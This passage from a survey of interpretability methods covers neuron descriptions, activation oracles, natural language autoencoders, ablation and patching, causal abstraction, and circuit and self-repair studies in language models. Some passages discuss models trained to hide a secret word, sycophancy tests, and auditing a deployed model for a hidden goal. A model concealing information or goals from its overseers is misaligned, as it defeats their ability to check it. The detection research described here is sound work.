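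Their simulation test improves on a plain correlation by measuring how much the errors affect the model's predictions. Deleting a neuron makes these predictions worse, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If 80% of the damage could be repaired, for example, that would be 58% of the total. The result also covers only strong activations.

The 95% figure sounds better than it would look in use, because most neurons are silent on most passages. Suppose a description is right 95% of the time on passages that activate a neuron and also 95% of the time on those that don't, and the neuron activates on 1% of passages. Among 10,000 passages, 100 activate the neuron, and the judge finds 95 of them. It also wrongly picks out 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 predicted activations are real, about 16%. The rarer the activations, the lower this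 share:

| Passages that activate the neuron | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The judge's predictions that the neuron will be inactive are far more reliable. When the neuron is active on 1% of passages, only 5 of 9,410 such predictions are wrong.

The balance between missed activations and false alarms matters as much as overall accuracy. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of test passages, half of which activate the neuron, and is then used on text where only 1% of passages do. If all its errors were false alarms, only 9% of the activations it predicted in that text would be real, whereas if they were all missed activations, every one would be. The accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers should report the two error rates separately.

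Random text is the right comparison for estimating false alarms in ordinary use, but it's an easy test for a description's wording to pass. A judge can tell passages about Colorado from random ones without knowing whether the Colorado neuron also activates on passages about Utah.

### One unit, several meanings

Testing on fresh passages doesn't help much if they all come from the same collection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites the OpenAI team's acknowledgement that a description can score well even if it describes only something that accompanies what the unit does. In different data, the two may not occur together.

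Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that one collection of text can suggest a clear description of a unit that other collections contradict. They took sentences from four collections and listed the ten from each that most strongly activated a given unit in BERT's final layer. On text from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

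The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units and in 14% of the random sets. For top sentences along random directions, the figure was 82%. Finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the unit meant anything in particular.

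Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ between collections. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten often resemble each other whatever the direction encodes. People also vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

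A few meanings did hold up. For 27.8% of pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in the Quora questions as the unit's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance.

These units were coordinates of BERT's running vector, not neurons inside an MLP block, so there was less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. That makes the study weak evidence against Cammarata's claim about neurons, but its warning about data applies to any unit. In the reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters asked for tests on system prompts and "glitch tokens" (odd strings that make a model misbehave), as well as on gibberish and jailbreaks. People often want an explanation because a model has done something strange, and the text that caused it may look nothing like the text used to write the descriptions.

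### Training a model to describe activations

Instead of describing units one at a time, researchers can train a language model to describe a whole activation vector. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds an activation **v** to the vector **h** at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as **h**:

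**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions in a chatbot's system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's training data included no activations from models with this kind of extra training.

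An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which are hard to come by for a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation **h** into a few short paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation **ĥ**. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for text that leads to a small error. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

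FVE = 1 − mean ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² / mean ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²,

where **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Since the reward doesn't require readable English, both models first train on Claude-written summaries of text, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the style of those summaries. Without this initial training, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

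The method has helped find at least one real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model represented the user as a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

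### Telling reading from guessing

A verbaliser could answer correctly without reading anything the other model had worked out, because the activation may contain enough of the input text for the verbaliser to recover it and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether existing tests could rule this out. They used questions in six categories, such as the currency of a country. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations.

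| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Verbaliser without special training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same model with only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Answers based on the text alone matched or beat the verbalisers' on average, so a good score on these questions couldn't show that a verbaliser was describing the model's internal processing. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. The ordinary Llama got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the trained verbaliser. On questions about athletes' sports, it got 76%, compared with the verbaliser's 84%.

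When the verbaliser had learned facts that the model under study had not, it also tended to supply them. An auditor might then conclude that a model encodes dangerous information when only the verbaliser does.

Secret words are a better test because the word isn't in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to training. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. In the paper's ablations, switching to these questions improved the oracle more than any other single change.

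Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B about the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was given either the text itself or the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. This suggests that Qwen's activations contain information that it can't report when asked.

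But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the clues. The verbaliser was also first trained on summaries from another Claude model, and may have learned from them to make such inferences. A stricter control would give the text, but no activations, to a copy of Qwen with comparable training.

Repeated sampling helps to filter out guesses. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. The filter raised the share of right answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, it would remove about 520 wrong answers and 280 right ones. It can't remove a wrong guess that the oracle makes every time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways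 of estimating an oracle's confidence and found that it's better to have the oracle score each possible answer if an auditor can list them.

Poor scoring can also make an oracle look like it is guessing when it isn't. On a test for sycophancy, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues was right exactly half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its probability of answering "Yes" was usually higher in the sycophantic cases. That probability scored 0.83 on the standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

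An oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't good evidence that the concept is absent either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines concepts that a linear probe can detect in an activation but an oracle does not report.

### What a good reconstruction shows

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic therefore judges a description by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it is true of the activation.

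In their example, a description says that a state activates on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the mention of "sorry" alone. If so, someone could replace the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

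Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether the claims are true. But the difference was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one, as expected from Šekrst and Geld's argument. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions improved. The experiment covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model is deciding or intending, which are harder to check.

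The researchers advise trusting broad themes over details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming important findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound but hard to follow where it matters most. For a hidden goal in a deployed model, there may be no independent record to check the description against.

Bazzani and Mossing found that optimising descriptions for reconstruction can make them less useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. Details that are useful to an auditor may do little to help the reconstructor, so other details can displace them.

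Rewarding factual accuracy throughout training made the descriptions less specific. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event, probably at a university, which is true but would fit thousands of other texts. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps reduced false claims with much less loss of detail.

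A description can also be accurate without helping anyone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs than it did from the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

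### The same methods on untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so it is a useful control for any method meant to show what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to heatmaps called saliency maps. They randomised a trained network's weights in stages, from the output layer back, and compared the maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharper pictures, changed little even after the later layers were randomised. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and some kinds of map again looked much the same.

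Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs gave plausible descriptions even for transformers with random weights. When they scored these descriptions automatically, the scores were in many settings similar to those for trained transformers. Hewitt and Liang had used control tasks to show the same weakness in probes, which could score well by memorising arbitrary labels.

One likely reason is that even a random transformer starts from the same vector each time it reads a given word, and much of that vector remains in later layers. An SAE can then find a latent for "stop", and a judge can predict its activations on new text. The description is true, but it describes a regularity in the text that the network has only passed along. A high score is better evidence of learning when it is clearly higher than the score for a random network of the same design. The trained network's advantage should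 be largest for descriptions that depend on context, such as one that distinguishes a bus stop from other uses of "stop".

The same control would be useful for verbalisers. If a random network's activations preserve most of the words in its input, a verbaliser trained on those activations could describe the text quite well. A verbaliser trained on the real model's activations would therefore provide evidence of what that model had computed only where its descriptions went beyond this baseline.

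## Testing an explanation by changing the network's activations

A description can predict when a neuron will activate and still be wrong about what the network does with the activation. To test this, researchers change the activation while the network is running and observe the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can intervene on neural networks more precisely than anyone can on weather, brains or economies. But the result depends on what they replace the original activation with and what they measure afterwards.

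### Removing a component's contribution

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, and a component outputs 9 for a singular subject and 11 for a plural one. A later unit subtracts 10, giving a signal of −1 or 1.

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Signal after subtracting 10 |
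|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 for every sentence |
| Mean | The average over a dataset, here 10 | 0 for every sentence |
| Resampled | The activation from a random sentence | −1 or 1, right half the time |

All three remove the information about number. But zero ablation also produces a signal ten times stronger than any the later unit normally gets, so a drop in performance might have little to do with the lost information. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network use a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation preserves that constant, but the signal of 0 it produces never occurs on a real sentence either.

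*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces an activation only with values that actually occur. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activation carries no information the task needs, not that the network could still do the task with any number in its place.

The choice also affects how important a component looks. Suppose the model gives the right verb form a probability of 99% when the signal is right, 50% when it is 0 and 1% when it is wrong. Mean ablation then raises the average loss from 0.01 to about 0.7, and resampling raises it to about 2.3, because the resampled signal is wrong half the time. Either result shows that the model uses the signal, but comparing one component's effect under mean ablation with another's under resampling would be a mistake.

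Mean ablation also requires a dataset to average over. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. An average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which the task requires. They therefore averaged over sentences built from the same template but with three different names.

### Copying an activation from another input

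Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give the example of a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the first MLP block's output with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and became the highest. Patching the second or third MLP block instead also changed the answer.

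The result can depend on which run receives the copy. Suppose two components each detect vacuum cleaners, and the network answers "vacuum cleaner" if either is active. Copying one component's activation from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run changes the answer. Copying it from the rain run into the vacuum cleaner run doesn't, because the other component is still active. A researcher who tried only the second test might conclude that neither component matters.

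Every patch needs its own run, which is slow for a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, as Arora and colleagues did for neurons, but uses the difference between the two activations instead of the activation itself:

change in output ≈ gradient · (new activation − original activation).

These estimates need checking with real patches, but Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda in which the results of real patches also varied with the metric and with how the researchers altered the input.

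The vacuum cleaner patch shows that the first MLP block's output carries information that distinguishes the two recordings. That information could be the pitch, the loudness or the category "vacuum cleaner". To narrow this down, researchers need a hypothesis that predicts the result of each swap.

### Predicting the result of a swap

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in the network stores *a* + *b*, and that a later layer adds *c*. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the value along that direction with the value it has on a source input, (4, 5, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 4 + 5 = 9 from the source to 3 from the base and output 12. If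 the direction stores *b* + *c* instead, the network should output 1 + (5 + 1) = 7.

The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 10, so neither prediction is an answer that the network would give to either input by itself. Not every source input is so informative, as the predictions for base input (1, 2, 3) show:

| What the direction stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 1) |
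|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 7 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 10 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues used (4, 5, 6) as the source input in their illustration, but an output of 12 would fit both *a* + *b* and *b* + *c*. If primes mark the source's numbers, the first hypothesis predicts *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* and the second predicts *a* + *b*′ + *c*′. These predictions are equal whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount, and here both increase by 3.

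If the researcher draws all the digits at random from 0 to 9, a network that really stored *b* + *c* would match the *a* + *b* hypothesis on only 6.7% of pairs, so random testing would soon expose the mistake. But some rival hypotheses disagree on only 1% of pairs, and a wrong one would then still match on 99%. It is more efficient to write down the rivals first and test the network on pairs where they disagree.

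Causal abstraction turns this into a general definition. A high-level algorithm explains a network, in this sense, if matched interventions on the two always give matching outputs. For the example, this means that

network(base, direction from source) = algorithm(base, *a* + *b* from source)

for every pair of inputs, with similar equations for the algorithm's other variables. Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the two outputs match. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues show that ablation, patching and causal scrubbing can all be described in the same framework.

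An IIA score depends on which pairs of base and source inputs are used. If the base and the source are always the same input, swapping does nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. With yes-or-no outputs, even a direction that doesn't affect the network's output can score 50%, because under the explanation, half the swaps may leave the answer unchanged.

Different metrics can give very different impressions of the same intervention. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) discuss a case in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov and colleagues had looked for a direction in GPT-2 that stores which of two names comes first, and measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. If the correct name's lead falls from 3 to 0.5, for example, the preference has shrunk by 83%, but the model still gives the same answer.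 In the MLP layers, IIA was at most 4.2%, so although the direction influences the model, anyone who used the hypothesis to predict the model's answers after a swap would nearly always be wrong.

### Swapping a direction instead of a unit

The rotated code for coloured shapes shows why swaps sometimes have to act on a direction. A red square is (0, √2) and a blue circle is (0, −√2). Suppose a researcher wants to give the red square the circle's colour. Swapping unit 1 does nothing, because it is 0 for both, and swapping unit 2 changes the shape as well as the colour. For a direction **v** of length 1, the swap is

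**h**(new) = **h**(base) + ((**h**(source) − **h**(base)) · **v**) **v**.

With the colour direction, (1, 1)/√2, this gives (−√2, 0), which is the blue square.

In a trained network, nobody knows the direction beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. DAS rotates a layer's activations, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed.

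Researchers had to choose the layer and the number of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the method that also learns the number of coordinates and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. A small network sees four objects and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

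(*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*).

So A, A, B, B is true and A, B, C, C is false. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The network solved the task perfectly, but this doesn't show that it used that algorithm. The table gives the best IIA in the network's first layer for several hypotheses and ways of choosing what to swap.

| Hypothesis about the first layer | How the researchers chose what to swap | Best IIA |
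|---|---|---|
| It stores whether each pair matches | Learned rotation | 1.00 |
| It stores whether each pair matches | Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
| It stores whether each pair matches | Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 |
| It stores whether the left pair matches | Learned rotation | 0.99 |
| It stores the first object's identity | Learned rotation | 0.52 |

A researcher who could swap only neurons would have rejected the obvious algorithm, although it describes the network perfectly when the swap can act on directions. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation. The first object's identity is a useful comparison, because DAS could search for a rotation there in the same way but scored little better than chance.

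A second experiment, with a BERT model, shows that a perfect IIA does not establish what a subspace stores. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to store whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently stored the identities of the two words, and BERT had not yet computed how they were related. The same check on the left pair in the equality task scored about 0.5, which suggests that the subspace found there does store the relation itself.

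Distributed alignment search could also raise interchange intervention accuracy on an untrained network whose hidden layer was far larger than its input. This is one of several ways a wrong explanation can pass an intervention test.

### Replacing everything the explanation allows

An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables at a time. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation by making every replacement that, according to the explanation, shouldn't change the output. In the addition example, the base input is again (1, 2, 3). The value along the *a* + *b* direction can come from (3, 0, 7), since 3 + 0 is also 3, and the value for *c* can come from any input that ends in 3. Everything that the explanation doesn't mention comes from a random input. If the explanation is right, the network should still output 6. If the direction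 instead stores *b* + *c*, it now holds 7 instead of 5, and the answer will usually be wrong.

The score is the share of the model's performance that remains, where 0% is how well the model would do if the correct answers were shuffled. The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. They had worked out which attention heads count the brackets and which check that no bracket closes before it opens. Their full explanation recovered 72% of the performance, and less specific versions recovered 84% and 88%.

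They also tested an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Lake Como" appears early in a text, these heads help the model predict "Como" after a later "Lake". The usual account of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance on text where such repetition is likely to help. An account that let information flow through more pathways recovered 86%. Some of that gain is automatic because each extra pathway in the explanation leaves less to replace, and an explanation that included every pathway would recover 100% without showing which ones matter.

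Causal scrubbing can't distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset. If *a* equalled *c* in every input, *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* would be the same number, and interchange interventions couldn't distinguish them either. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out components that normally worsen the model's performance, because resampling them may improve performance and so hide other gaps in the explanation.

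In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to stop doing interpretability research. He suspected that few others had adopted the method because it "makes your explanations look bad", and he doubted that anyone had explained a non-toy model very faithfully. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. The two views are compatible, though the bracket results suggest that even a small model can be hard to explain completely.

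### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification was for a few years the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model. In this task, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

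The researchers worked backwards from the output, patching only the paths from one component to another to see which heads mattered. Three "name mover" heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. Four other heads reduce the name movers' attention to John, using signals from earlier heads that detect the repetition of John's name. The researchers also tested whether the name movers would copy any name they attended to. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

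The finished circuit had 26 heads. Wang and colleagues measured its performance mainly by the logit difference, the score for Mary minus the score for John before the model turns scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 in the full model. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit changed it by 0.46, so they say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The circuit includes only attention heads. The MLP blocks stayed in place throughout, and the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

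A circuit with fewer heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference, missing it by only 0.1. But it lacked heads that the researchers had good evidence for, so matching the model's performance isn't enough to show that a circuit is complete. They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally. This held fairly well for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the two logit differences reached 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original score.

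The circuit did support a prediction about new inputs. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. After a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model predicted John over Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the longer text wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved in ways their account didn't cover.

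Later work did not overturn the outline but raised doubts about whether it was complete. According to Shlegeris, causal scrubbing gave "mediocre results" for the circuit. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its prompts right, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Choosing the better of two names is easier than ranking the right name above every other token, which may explain part of the difference.

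The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main types of head, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows, although the model wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may therefore be reproducing it from training data.

### When later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour and partly make up for an ablation.

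Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the names task to two heads that normally lower the scores of names already copied, and that do this less when the name movers are removed because there is less to suppress.

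Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the correct token's score without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair after ablating many late attention heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

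Part of the repair occurs because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the scores. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against zero ablation partly because it changes the length of the stream the most.

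Some MLP neurons also contribute because they normally cancel part of what a head adds, and they cancel less when the head is ablated. The backup name movers seem to be ordinary name movers that don't normally move names in Wang and colleagues' sentences. On more general text, they sometimes move names without any ablation. They also did so on the original task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. One possible explanation is that the first head to copy the name also removes the signal that the name still needs to be copied.

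Self-repair makes a negative ablation result hard to interpret. A small effect might mean that the component does nothing, or that it does a lot but other components can replace it. Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits are often still reliable, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that their effects stand out even when partly repaired. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components, and the effects may also differ on new data. It helps to compare a component's direct effect with the effect of ablating it, and to ablate it together with its likely replacements.

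The test for plural subjects in BERT needs the same precaution. If deleting the direction in layer 8 doesn't change the model's preference for "wave" or "waves", BERT may still use the direction. A probe on layers 9 to 12 can show whether the information has come back, perhaps because attention heads have copied it again from the subject. If it has, the researcher can delete it there too and check whether the preference changes.

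## Why a wrong explanation can pass an intervention test

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. An intervention can also mislead in the opposite direction, by changing the output exactly as an explanation predicts even when the explanation is wrong about how the network works.

### A swap that switches on an idle unit

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, although changing it would change the output. Information about the subject's number reaches the output by another route.

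The base sentence is singular, so its state is (1, 0), and the source sentence is plural, so its state is (−1, 0). Swapping unit 1 does nothing because nothing reads it, and swapping unit 2 does nothing because it is 0 in both. But suppose a researcher swaps along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The value along it is 1/√2 for the base and −1/√2 for the source, so the new state is

(1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2) (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

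Unit 2 is now −1, a value it never takes on a real sentence, and the output changes. If a negative value in unit 2 favours plural verbs, the researcher will conclude that the diagonal stores grammatical number.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call unit 1 disconnected and unit 2 dormant. They also built a three-unit network in which the misleading swap works perfectly. The network turns an input *x* into the state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it copies *x*. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

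| What is swapped | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping the value along the diagonal gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Ablation is also misleading here, because setting the value along the diagonal to zero makes the output 0 for every input. The last row shows the mistake, since swapping both units in full has no effect on the output.

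### The same effect in GPT-2

MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the task of choosing between two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name came first, and name mover heads in later layers use the signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for name order in this block's neuron activations and another in the residual stream just after the block. They tested both directions on new names, objects and places and on a new sentence template. The swap was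 meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and a value above 100% in the middle column below means that it did so on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the block's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
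| Residual stream direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that nothing downstream uses is removed, and swapping the whole MLP block's activations slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks.

The theory also predicts that a search for the strongest effect should find an equal mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The effect of a direction at an angle *α* between the two is proportional to cos *α* sin *α*, which is largest at 45 degrees. In the direction that DAS found, the disconnected part had length 0.65 and the rest 0.75. For a random direction, these lengths would be about 0.87 and 0.5.

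When the researchers replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect. That effect can't be evidence of something GPT-2 learned to do in that block, because the learned weights were gone. The researchers expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, replacing the activation along one direction with its value from "The Colosseum is in" could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the change in output again disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This helps explain a finding by Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP block's weights. They had found that ROME works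 even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, which also relies on its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next step, so a faithful representation may well have a disconnected part. If so, Makelov and colleagues found an ordinary feature of distributed codes.

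They use the three-unit network as an example, where everyone accepts that unit 3 carries *x*. The output reads only the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of unit 3's direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is disconnected from the output. Swapping the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping only the connected part changes it from 1 to 1.8. That is 20% of the full effect, so the accepted direction fails the test meant to expose illusions.

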